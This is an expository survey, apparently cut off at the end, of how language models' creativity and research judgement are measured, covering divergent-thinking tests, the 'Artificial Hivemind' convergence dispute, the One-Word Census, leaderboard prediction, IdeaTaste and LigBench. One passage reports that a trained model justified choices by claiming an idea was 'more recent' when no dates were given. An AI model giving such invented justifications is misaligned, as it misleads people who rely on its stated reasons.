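LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench test a model's judgement of creative writing. The model reads two finished stories and picks one, so each pair is a choice item. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73% measures how well it predicts what the forum's users like. A high score is not enough to show that a model also writes well. Among the models that played Oogiri, the one that agreed least with people about what was funny wrote the funniest replies.

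When pairwise comparison is used to test writers rather than judges, the contestants write the stories and the judge stays the same. The judge's errors shrink the measured differences between writers. Suppose readers prefer model X's story to model Y's on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with readers 73% of the time, with errors that fall at random. X then wins 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 54.6% of the judge's verdicts, a lead that would exceed the margin of error after about 450 prompts. With a judge that agrees with readers 53.9% of the time, X wins only 50.8%, and the test would need about 16,000 prompts. Adding prompts would not correct a constant bias, such as the Oogiri judges' preference for machine-written jokes.

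## Unusual uses and open prompts: measuring novelty

A joke or a story can succeed without being very new, but the Alternative Uses Test, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford described in the 1960s, emphasizes novelty. The test-taker gets the name of a common object, such as a fork or a paperclip, and has a few minutes to list as many unusual uses for it as possible. Guilford wanted to measure divergent thinking, the ability to find many different answers to a question that has no single right one.

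Suppose someone lists five uses for an umbrella: a walking stick, a stick for keeping dogs away, a hook for pulling down branches, a sunshade, and a bowl that hangs upside down in a cherry tree to catch the fruit as someone shakes the trunk. The standard method gives this list four scores. Fluency is the number of uses, here five. Flexibility is the number of different kinds of use, and a marker who treats the first three as versions of "long stick" would count three kinds. Originality is how rare the uses are among other people's answers. Elaboration is how much detail the uses contain, and nearly all the detail here is in the last one.

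A multiple-choice item could show the same five uses and require the model to pick the most original. It would not measure fluency, flexibility or elaboration, because the item writer would already have decided the number of uses, their variety and their level of detail.

### Writing hypotheses or marking them on a list

In the 1970s, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, studied this kind of loss in people. They used Formulating Hypotheses, a test that Frederiksen and Ward designed to resemble the work of a research psychologist (*Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, 1978). Each item describes a study and its main finding, and the candidate writes hypotheses that might explain the finding. In one item, children who weighed under 1,500 grams at birth have an average IQ of 84.8, and those who weighed 2,500 to 3,000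 grams average 95.9. A candidate might suggest that poverty lowers both birth weight and IQ, or that very small babies more often suffer brain damage.

Trained scorers assigned each hypothesis to a category on a prepared list, and a computer turned the categories into six scores. Three measured quality: the average for all the hypotheses, the score of the best one according to the scoring system, and the score of the one the candidate had marked as best, which also tested the candidate's judgement. The other three were the number of hypotheses, the number of unusual ones, and the number that were both unusual and good. A hypothesis generally counted as unusual if it made up no more than 5% of all the answers to that item.

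This takes a lot of skilled labour, so the organisation also made a machine-scorable version, in which candidates marked hypotheses on a list. Ward, Frederiksen and Carlson (1980) compared the two versions in *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine-Scorable Forms of a Test*. They had already reported the results in *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test* (Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward, 1978). In the study, 172 final-year psychology students completed six written items and then eight machine-scorable ones.

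Two tests can correlate weakly just because each is unreliable, so the researchers corrected for that. The standard correction is

*r*(corrected) = *r*(observed) / √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, or how consistently each one measures whatever it measures. If two forms correlate at 0.40 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80, the corrected figure is 0.40/√0.56 = 0.53. Two forms that measured the same ability would come out near 1. Carlson and colleagues found corrected correlations too low for the forms to count as equivalent, and they were lowest for the scores based on the number of hypotheses.

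The students also took separate tests of reasoning, knowledge and divergent thinking. Quality scores from both forms were substantially related to reasoning, cognitive flexibility and knowledge of psychology, as were scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), the usual admission test for American graduate schools. Only the number scores from the written form were related to divergent thinking. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the written form would add new information to the GRE, but the machine-scorable form would add little.

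The likely reason is that students only have to accept a tenth hypothesis to mark it on a list, but have to think of one themselves to write it. Every student took the written form first, so practice or tiredness may have lowered the correlations somewhat. The order is less likely to explain why one score lost its link with divergent thinking while the quality scores stayed much the same.

The lost ability seems to matter outside the test. Frederiksen and Ward gave Formulating Hypotheses and three similar written tests to about 3,500 applicants to graduate school, and later asked them about their first year. Scores based on the number of ideas were related to achievements such as publishing papers and building research apparatus. GRE scores predicted those achievements less well, but better predicted the quality of the department a student attended.

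A more recent experiment only partly supports the older one. Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg (2019), in *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other*, converted similar tasks to multiple choice, including one that originally asked for alternative explanations of why a child cries whenever her nanny collects her from nursery school. Scores on the converted versions were more closely related to SAT Reading and a number-series test, but not to two other conventional ability tests. Providing options therefore seems to make a test of ideas more like a test of ordinary academic ability, though not by every measure.

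The written form was still expensive to score. Carlson and Ward (1988), in *A New Look at Formulating Hypotheses Items*, named this expense as one of two main issues to solve before anyone could use such items in a real examination, and they looked for ways to have computers recognise the answers. Model judges could now do this scoring cheaply.

### A small originality score

Scoring rarity requires no judge once someone has sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning. Suppose the umbrella question has a pool of 100 answers. The table gives three rarity scores for five of them: one point for any use that makes up at most 5% of the pool, one minus the use's share of the pool, and the surprisal, which is −log₂ of the share.

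| Use (invented pool of 100 answers) | Times in the pool | 5% rule | 1 − share | Surprisal, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking stick | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Sunshade | 25 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Keeping dogs away | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| Catching cherries | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 5.6 |
| Boiling a Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 6.6 |

Surprisal rises by one bit each time a use becomes half as common. It separates rare answers from very rare ones, which the middle column hardly does. The last answer is nonsense, but all three rules give it full or nearly full marks, so someone still has to check that an umbrella could be used that way.

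How the researcher combines the scores also matters. Suppose Ana lists the first four uses and Ben lists only the cherries. Adding up the "1 − share" scores gives Ana 3.13 and Ben 0.98, while averaging them gives Ana 0.78 and Ben 0.98. The sum rewards long lists, so it measures fluency a second time, but the average penalises Ana for also listing ordinary ideas. Both results depend on the pool, since the cherries might be the most common answer among fruit farmers.

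### When the key is a prompt

Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, tested whether models can judge unusual uses. Four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) each wrote 15 uses for each of five objects, 300 in all. Because every list had a fixed length and every use had to be about five words long, the researchers dropped the four standard scores and asked only for an overall judgement of creativity.

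A third of the uses came from a prompt for "common" uses and a third from a prompt for "creative" ones. The rest, labelled "highly creative", came from a long prompt with detailed advice on being creative, followed by four rounds of scolding, such as "Really? Is this the best you can do?" For a cotton swab, Claude's common use was removing nail polish from cuticles, its creative use was making miniature snowmen, and its highly creative use was mopping a dolls' house.

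The same four models then either scored all the uses from 1 to 5 or ranked them. In one version they saw all 60 uses for an object at once, and in another they saw groups of 12. For each object, the researchers averaged the results by writer and prompt, which left 12 averages to put in order. The key placed the four "highly creative" averages first, the four "creative" averages next and the four "common" averages last.

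Rank correlations with this key ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, depending on the judge and the method. Across the four methods, the average correlation between any two judges was between 0.77 and 0.87, although GPT-4 and Gemini correlated at only 0.60 when they ranked 60 uses at once. Scoring matched the key better than ranking did. No model appeared to favour the uses it had generated.

The answer key labels each of the 300 uses by the prompt that produced it, because the long prompt had led to more creative answers in earlier work. No person rated the uses for this key. A correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that Claude could tell which prompt a group of uses came from, which is a good sign of judgement only if the prompts worked every time. Some of the examples cast doubt on this. GPT-4's "highly creative" use for a cotton swab was to replace a stylus, and GPT-4o's was to make surgical sutures,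 which sounds unsafe and impractical.

The answer key is also partly circular, because the long prompt gave the writers a definition of creative uses as unexpected but practical, and the judges received nearly the same definition. A model that writes to a definition and another that marks by it can agree even if neither matches what people find creative.

The lowest correlations are also less impressive than they look. Suppose a judge puts the four "common" groups last and orders the other eight at random. If the groups from each prompt count as tied, its average correlation with the key is 0.75. A judge could therefore almost reach 0.77 just by telling common uses from unusual ones. The higher correlations show that the judges usually separated the upper two levels as well, but this was easier with averages of five uses than it would have been with single ideas.

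### Distance between words

The Divergent Association Task doesn't give the test-taker an object to find uses for, and it doesn't need a judge. The test-taker writes ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones. The program turns each word into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The distance between two words is 100 × (1 − similarity), and the score is the average distance over all 21 pairs.

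For example, if "rain" and "umbrella" have a similarity of 0.60, "rain" and "verdict" 0.10, and "umbrella" and "verdict" 0.05, the distances are 40, 90 and 95, and the score is their average, 75. Replacing "umbrella" with a word unrelated to rain would raise the score.

In people, scores on this task correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Test, possibly because it is hard to think of unrelated words when "rain" tends to bring "umbrella" to mind. A computer can avoid this difficulty by picking words at random. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared nouns drawn at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, with lists from a range of commercial and open models available by January 2026. No model family scored higher than the random draws at any setting tested. Most families scored higher when the prompt named the test and told them to maximise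 their score, so familiarity with the test helps.

This is strong evidence against using the task to rank models. The task requires only unrelated words, and a random list meets that requirement very well. The task may still measure something about people, who can't draw words at random from memory.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The model has to write ten nouns as different from one another as possible but all associated with the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote words such as "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". Novelty is again the average distance between the words. Appropriateness is 100 × (1 + similarity to the cue), averaged over the same seven words, so a list of words about plumbing would now score badly on appropriateness for "unity".

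Only novelty counts towards the final score. Appropriateness is a pass/fail check, which a model passes if its average appropriateness over 539 cues is higher than that of random words by a statistically reliable margin. Every model passed at every setting. With so many cues, even a slight connection between responses and cues could produce a reliable difference, so the check excludes random responses but requires little relevance.

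Smaller, faster models generally scored higher on novelty, and larger ones stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesize that training makes models more appropriate but less creative. Part of the trade-off is geometric. If seven words have an average similarity of 0.6 to the cue, their average similarity to one another can't be lower than about 0.25, so their novelty can't exceed about 75. At an average of 0.5, the ceiling is about 87. A model that stays close to the cue therefore has a lower maximum novelty score, however inventive it is, so it makes more sense to report both novelty and similarity to the cue than to rank models by novelty alone.

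### What advertising professionals preferred

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), a study by the company Springboards.ai, tested models on tasks closer to paid creative work than word lists or uses for paperclips. Sixteen models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered briefs for 100 brands with an insight of under ten words, a campaign idea, or a "wild idea" that might make headlines. Then 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy compared pairs of answers without seeing the models' names, and either picked the better one or said that the two were too similar.

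The 11,012 comparisons showed only small differences between the models. DeepSeek Chat ranked first and GPT-3.5 Turbo last, but the fitted Bradley-Terry strengths imply that the top model would beat the bottom one only 61% of the time. The ranking also varied by task and by participants' nationality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on wild ideas but was comparatively weak on insights. American participants favoured o3, which ranked lower among Australian and British participants.

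Bhat and colleagues then tried to reproduce the professionals' ranking without them. Rankings from three set-ups with model judges correlated weakly and inconsistently with the human one, and each set-up had its own biases. Scores adapted from standard creativity tests, including the Divergent Association Task, only partly carried over to the advertising work.

The models' win rates are so close that any substitute for the professionals would find it hard to reproduce their ranking. Each model appeared in about 1,400 comparisons, which gives its win rate a margin of error of two to three percentage points, and many of the models in the middle are separated by less than that. A second group of professionals might well have ranked them differently. The study still doesn't support replacing the professionals, since a judge that can't reproduce their ranking is of little use to an agency, whatever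 the reason.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in answers to general open-ended requests. Scores from language models, reward models and model judges matched average human ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when the rated items are nearly alike. But an agency would need the judge to compare creative work that has passed a first selection, and such work is usually similar in quality.

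The marketing study also measured how much each model's answers varied, which its pairwise comparisons couldn't show. Each model answered each brief ten times, and variety was the average distance between the embeddings of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied most, while Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to give similar answers. For campaign ideas, ranking the models by variety gave quite a different order from ranking them by preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most variety but ranked low in preference, while Llama 3.1 405B was among the three most popular models even though its answers were similar. An agency that wants ten ideas to discuss would therefore choose a different model from an agency that wants only one.

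### Fifty answers to the same prompt

To measure novelty, a researcher has to ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. The slogan "Let it pour" looks fresh when a model suggests it to one umbrella shop, but it isn't fresh if the model suggests it to every umbrella shop in the country. A researcher can't detect this repetition from a single answer or a multiple-choice item.

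Jiang and colleagues did this for more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each of the 25 wrote 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For the motto about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave identical replies. Jiang and colleagues call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind" and worry that it could make human thinking more uniform over time.

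Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They reduced the embeddings of all the answers to two dimensions and plotted them. The answers seemed to form just two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged this example in September. They collected 750 new answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. They also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 open models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. A river appeared in 90.2% of those, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

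So the second group largely disappears, but the answers are hardly more varied for it. One idea dominates, followed by a long tail of rare ones. Schaeffer and colleagues summarise such patterns with the effective number of ideas, which is *e* raised to the entropy of the shares:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Two ideas with half the answers each give *N* = 2. One idea with 90% of the answers and ten others with 1% each give *N* = 1.74, even though there are eleven ideas. *N* is therefore useful only together with the share of the most common idea. Among the 617 new answers that offered a single metaphor, *N* was 1.86 and 85.1% used the river.

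Repetition was also easier to show with time than with other topics. Schaeffer and colleagues had chosen 11 other topics, such as love, silence and travel, before collecting any data. When they ranked all 12 by how similar each model's own answers were, the answers about time were the least varied.

### Similar compared with what?

The larger dispute is about the 0.8 figure. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported only that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request will nearly always score higher than that, because they share a topic, a language and usually a length. Slogans for an umbrella shop written by two different people would too. The paper's text as of October 2026 describes this range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

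For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas from the text alone. The typical similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

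That makes the original figures much weaker evidence of convergence, but they are still some evidence. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of same-request pairs were above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains.

Another of the original measures has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to a request, took the 50 most similar ones and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count could be as low as one if each model's answers were similar to each other but different from those of other models. If the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

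Neither team reports a comparison with people, which is the most serious gap. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do the same may be faithfully copying human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

They also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method intended to increase variety left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as concluding that developers need to change how they train models, but the October text is milder and calls training one part of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five other prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five raised the variety of the embeddings on most measures.

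It is less clear whether the models had more ideas. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be labelled fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers without a clear idea also roughly doubled, so some of the extra variety may have been vagueness.

### One word from 105 models

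Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, ran a simpler experiment without embeddings, asking models for one-word answers so that a program could count exact matches. The first version covered 44 models. The October version covers 105, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and gives most of them each of 96 prompts eight times. For nearly all the prompts, the model has to name a member of a category, such as a tree or a cheese, but for one it only has to pick a word.

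"Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to that last prompt. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer accounted for at least 80% of responses. The short format didn't create this pattern, because "oak" still led with 95% when Parikh removed the one-word rule. Models that avoided the most common answer often gave the same alternative, and 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

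Word frequency explains little of this. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models named it only 4 times in 828 vegetables, while they named "carrot" 92% of the time. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer's share would have averaged 12% across categories, rather than the actual 63%.

Each model's score is the average surprisal of its answers, measured against the answers of all the other models. The formula adds one to every count, so that an answer nobody else gave has a high score and not an infinite one:

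*s* = −log₂((count + 1) / (*N* + *V*))

*N* is the number of answers by other models and *V* is the number of distinct answers. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers when asked to name a tree, 790 of them "oak", and there were 20 distinct answers in all. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/852) = 0.1 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/852) = 9.7 bits.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, 5.30. Nearly a third of Phi-4's answers came from no other model. In a sample of 22 of these, 15 were valid, such as "chrysanthemum", and most of the rest were outside the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. When Parikh had Phi-4 give only its most probable answer, its score fell by about two bits, so much of its apparent originality came from random variation.

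Claude Fable 5 differed in another way. Most models named cheddar, but it said "gouda" in all eight tries, and it chose "mango" as its fruit just as consistently. Those answers are novel compared with other models' answers, but not compared with its own answers on other tries. A single originality score can't separate these two kinds of novelty, so the census also reports how many distinct answers each model gave.

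Unlike the two studies of longer answers, Parikh's census compares models with people, using published records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. In 18 of the 20 categories found in both the census and those records, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. The models also tended to leave out the answers that people give second, such as oranges for fruit. In open models with saved training stages, the largest single shift towards the shared answers came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies.

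This is better evidence of convergence than the embedding scores, but it is still limited. "Oak" is a good reply to a request for a tree when nobody has asked for an unusual one. The census measures what models do by default, so a model with a low score might still write a surprising slogan when asked for one.

Exact matching makes free text almost as easy and repeatable to score as multiple choice, but it limits answers to one word. It also measures rarity only within a pool of models, so "Gouda" counts as rare even though the cheese is common in supermarkets. *CreativityPrism*, a collection of creativity tests for language models, left out genuine novelty to keep its scoring automatic. Someone has to search for earlier uses of a slogan to establish that it is new to the world and not just to the sample.

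## Research ideas: predicting the better one and proposing new ones

In the umbrella shop example, the number of customers decided which slogan was best. Machine-learning research has a similar measure in leaderboards, which are public tables that rank methods by their scores on one benchmark. Anyone can look up which of two ideas worked better, so a test of research judgement can use that result as its answer key instead of someone's opinion.

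### Picking the idea that scored higher

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) makes two-option choice items from these tables. The dataset, from May 2026, has 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, mostly for language tasks such as answering questions. The model reads a description of what the benchmark measures and of each idea, then predicts which idea will score higher. The correct answer is the idea that scored higher on the benchmark.

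A language model wrote the descriptions from the original papers, leaving out results, names and dates. To remove near-ties, the researchers only paired ideas whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on their leaderboard. They kept 869 pairs for testing and checked the descriptions in those pairs by hand. No idea appeared in both the training and the test pairs.

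To offset position bias, each model saw every pair in both orders and earned credit only if it was right both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, but one that picks the same description both times for an irrelevant reason, such as alphabetical order, scores about 50%. So a score must be above 50% to clearly show judgement.

| Model (2024 to 2025) | Before training on the task | After training |
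|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.1% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | not trained |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | not trained |

Qwen3-8B scored 20.1% before training, which is below the guessing level and suggests that it often chose options by their position. After training, it beat GPT-5 by 16 points. GPT-5 had no training on the task, so the comparison shows how much past examples help, not that a small model has more knowledge of research.

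### Checks for leaked results

The items might have contained cues to the results. Wording probably wasn't one, because the trained Qwen still scored 80.4% after another model rewrote the winning ideas. Length wasn't a useful cue either, since the winner had the longer description in only 52% of test pairs.

Age is a stronger cue. Methods improve over time, and when the two ideas in a test pair came from different years, the newer one won 72% of the time. The descriptions have no dates, but the technique often indicates the period. A model that always picked the newer idea, and kept to an arbitrary choice when both came from the same year, would score about 67%. The trained Qwen did better. It was right on 69.7% of the pairs that the older idea won, where a rule based on age would always fail, and on 65.4% of the pairs from the same year. The same-year figure is probably the fairest measure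 of its judgement, and it is well below the headline 77.1%.

The models' original training data may also have included the papers and their results. Mule and colleagues argue that the models would then have done better without the study's training. This isn't a strong argument, because that training may have taught Qwen to use results already in its original training data. A better check uses 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results from 2024 or later. The trained Qwen scored 45.7% on these and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both are below the 50% expected from guessing which idea is better and keeping the same choice when the order is swapped. These pairs are harder because they include near-ties. Qwen's score on them rose from 3.6% before the study's training, but much of that gain could come from learning to ignore the order of the options.

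Only 52 of the pairs consist entirely of papers from 2025. The trained Qwen got 28 of them right and GPT-5 got 25, a difference far too small to show which is better. A version of Qwen trained to reason before answering scored 67.5% on 1,750 pairs that another team assembled, which is better evidence that the skill carries over.

However, this version often gave superficial reasons for its choices, such as that an idea was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates.

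### What a higher score leaves out

Even perfect predictions of benchmark scores would not show which idea was more valuable. The Efficient Audio Transformer, a method for classifying sounds, leads one benchmark and ranks much lower on another, where its 96% is still close to the best score of 99.1%. The trained Qwen predicted both results correctly. It had learned that which idea scores higher depends on the benchmark, but this is little help to someone deciding whether the method was worth inventing.

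A leaderboard gives no credit to a method that scores one point lower at a tenth of the cost, or to an experiment that explains why the leading method works. A team with more computing power can also push a mediocre idea above a good one. And a leaderboard lists only ideas that somebody finished and reported, so it includes few that failed completely. A research group choosing what to try next has to weed those out too.

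### Proposals from a frozen library

The leaderboard items test whether models can judge ideas, but not whether they can produce them. For *IdeaTaste*, a November 2026 benchmark, Zhong, Xu and colleagues had models write research proposals and compared these with what researchers did next. They collected the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, with 30,000 to 95,000 papers per area. For comparison, they gathered 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

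Six models, released between April 2025 and September 2026, worked as agents, with up to 20 steps to search the frozen literature, take notes and revise a draft before submitting one proposal. Some agents received only the definition of their area, while others also received a topic, an overview of the field or access to earlier proposals. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and the main comparison used 300 per group.

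The matching of ideas works as follows:

1. A language model reduces every proposal and every 2026 paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan.
2. For each 2026 paper, a search through titles and abstracts finds the five nearest proposals.
3. A judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares the paper with each of the five, part by part. A part of the paper counts as covered if at least one proposal matches it.
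4. Each part gets a weight of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the share of 2026 papers that match one of their five nearest fellow papers on that part.
5. The paper's score is the weight of its covered parts divided by the weight of all five. The group's score is the average over all the 2026 papers.

The weight is the same surprisal that measured the rarity of umbrella uses. If half of the papers share their motivation with a near neighbour, then *p* = 0.5 and motivation has a weight of 1. If only one paper in 20 shares its approach, then *p* = 0.05 and the approach has a weight of 4.3. With only these two parts, covering a paper's motivation would earn 1/5.3, or 19%, of the credit and covering its approach would earn 81%, so the formula gives little credit for noticing a problem that many papers address.

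Real papers seldom match each other on the parts that the formula weights most heavily. In automated research, 38% of the 2026 papers shared a motivation with a near neighbour, but only 4.5% shared an approach and 3.0% a research plan. Approach and plan carry about 70% of the formula's total weight in that area. When Zhong and colleagues scored the 2026 papers against one another, they therefore got only 10.5% in automated research and at most 13.9% in any of the four areas. They call these scores the human level.

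The models reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and about 26% on citations. Citation similarity is the number of sources two documents share divided by the number of distinct sources they cite in total, so two documents that share 10 sources out of 40 score 0.25.

The human level is hard to match, partly because each paper had between 1,135 and 5,187 others to resemble, while a group had only 300 proposals. Researchers could also read each other's work during 2026, but the agents could not. Group size explains only part of the gap, because two models still fell far short when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers. The difference in what they could read is harder to remove, so Zhong and colleagues treat the human level as a reference line, not as a comparison under equal conditions.

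The models don't seem to have benefited from any test papers in their training data. The two models from 2025 can't have been trained on any 2026 paper, yet they reached 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four models from 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data end in March 2026, did about equally well on papers from before and after that date, relative to the human level for each period.

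### The same problem, a different approach

The proposals matched the 2026 papers much more closely in their problems and motivations than in their approaches and plans. One paper deals with models made of many specialist parts, called experts, only a few of which work on any given word. Fetching experts from slow storage takes time, so the paper's solution is to train the component that chooses experts to reuse recent ones. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B proposed predicting which experts would be needed and fetching them early, without changing the model. Another agent running Qwen3.8-27B proposed nearly the same solution as the paper's.

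The test counts early fetching as not matching the approach, but the comparison doesn't show that it would work less well. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they define taste descriptively, as agreement with what a community chose to do, and warn that low matching doesn't by itself mean low quality. In the main text, they draw the stronger conclusion that low matching reflects "a deficit in research taste".

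The differences between models are also evidence against treating the matching score as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest ratings despite having some of the lowest matching scores.

### Are the unmatched proposals the most novel ones?

A proposal that resembles no 2026 paper might be a bad idea or one that nobody else has had. A test that rewards resemblance to those papers gives both a low score, so it can't distinguish them.

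The unmatched proposals probably aren't just old ideas. In automated research, Zhong and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals with the literature up to 2025. The proposals overlapped with it less (4% to 6%) than the 2026 papers did (10%). Although part of the papers' overlap comes from research groups continuing their own earlier projects, the proposals' value is more in doubt than their novelty.

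To assess value, 11 experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. Every document got two reviews. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Papers with a match | Proposals with a match | Papers without a match | Proposals without a match |
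|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 50.0 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 37.9 |
| Contribution | 53.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| Feasibility | 74.5 | 66.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 69.0 | 54.2 | 72.4 | 46.6 |

The unmatched proposals came last on every measure. Zhong and colleagues conclude that they are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. But they trail the matched proposals by only about a point in overall rating and less than half a point in contribution. The largest gap between the two is 7.6 points, in expected success. If scores for individual proposals typically vary by 25 points, which is one step on the reviewers' five-step scale, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of 48 is about 10 points, so chance could explain even the largest gap.

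The review form also had no score for novelty. Reviewers rated how likely a study was to succeed, and an approach can look risky just because it is unfamiliar. The comparison was also biased towards the papers, because reviewers read abstracts, and the abstract of a finished paper usually reports that the method worked. Reviewers weren't told the source, but they labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and some may have given lower scores to work they thought was AI-generated.

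The review is fair evidence about the typical unmatched proposal, which reviewers found no better than a matched one and perhaps less practical. It can't rule out a few excellent ones, because they would barely change an average over 48 proposals. One reviewer rated an unmatched proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 75 overall and took it for a human paper.

Carrying out the proposals would be a better test. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts rated ideas from models more highly, but the advantage narrowed once people had carried the ideas out. This suggests that experts can overrate an idea because it looks original on paper, and they may also underrate one that looks odd.

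### Conference reviewers as the standard

*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) scores new ideas by comparing them with papers that reviewers have already scored. The collection holds 11,164 papers, including rejected ones, submitted to three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Because reviewers at some conferences score more harshly than at others, the team first shifted the scores so that each conference had the same average.

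A new idea gets a provisional score between 0 and 5. A model judge then compares it with similar papers from the collection, one at a time, and after each comparison the score moves by

*K* × (*S* − *E*)

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *E* is the expected result under a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry formula from the joke rankings, and *K* starts at 0.5. If an idea with a score of 2.5 meets a paper with a score of 3.0, *E* is 0.32. A win raises the idea by 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and a loss lowers it by 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16. *K* then shrinks by 5% after every comparison. The score is therefore bound to settle, whether or not it settles in the right place.

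The judgements are far from perfect. On 269 pairs of similar papers, GPT-5 picked the one with the higher overall rating 82% of the time and the one with the higher contribution score 70% of the time. GPT-4o scored 55% on overall ratings, close to chance. In a separate check on 100 pairs, the model judge agreed with PhD-level researchers between 71% and 79% of the time, depending on which quality they judged.

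Wang and colleagues show that the method tolerates such errors. With no added errors, the final scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the known scores. When the team introduced errors into 30% of the judgements, the correlation fell to 0.75. As in the joke rankings, though, averaging doesn't remove a constant bias, and this experiment didn't test for one.

LigBench's own results suggest that its judge favours the way recent models describe ideas. The team had several models write 110 ideas each and ranked the models by average score. GPT-5.2 came first with 3.97 for overall rating, followed by GPT-5 with 3.69, while GPT-4.1 scored 1.00 and GPT-4o 0.67. The order is plausible. But when the team scored 50 papers from a leading 2025 conference in the field by the same method, the accepted ones averaged only 2.55. A biased judge is a more likely explanation for this gap than GPT-5.2's quick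 ideas being far better than typical accepted papers. LigBench may still rank similar models correctly, but its scores are not a safe basis for comparing models with people.

### One researcher's preferences

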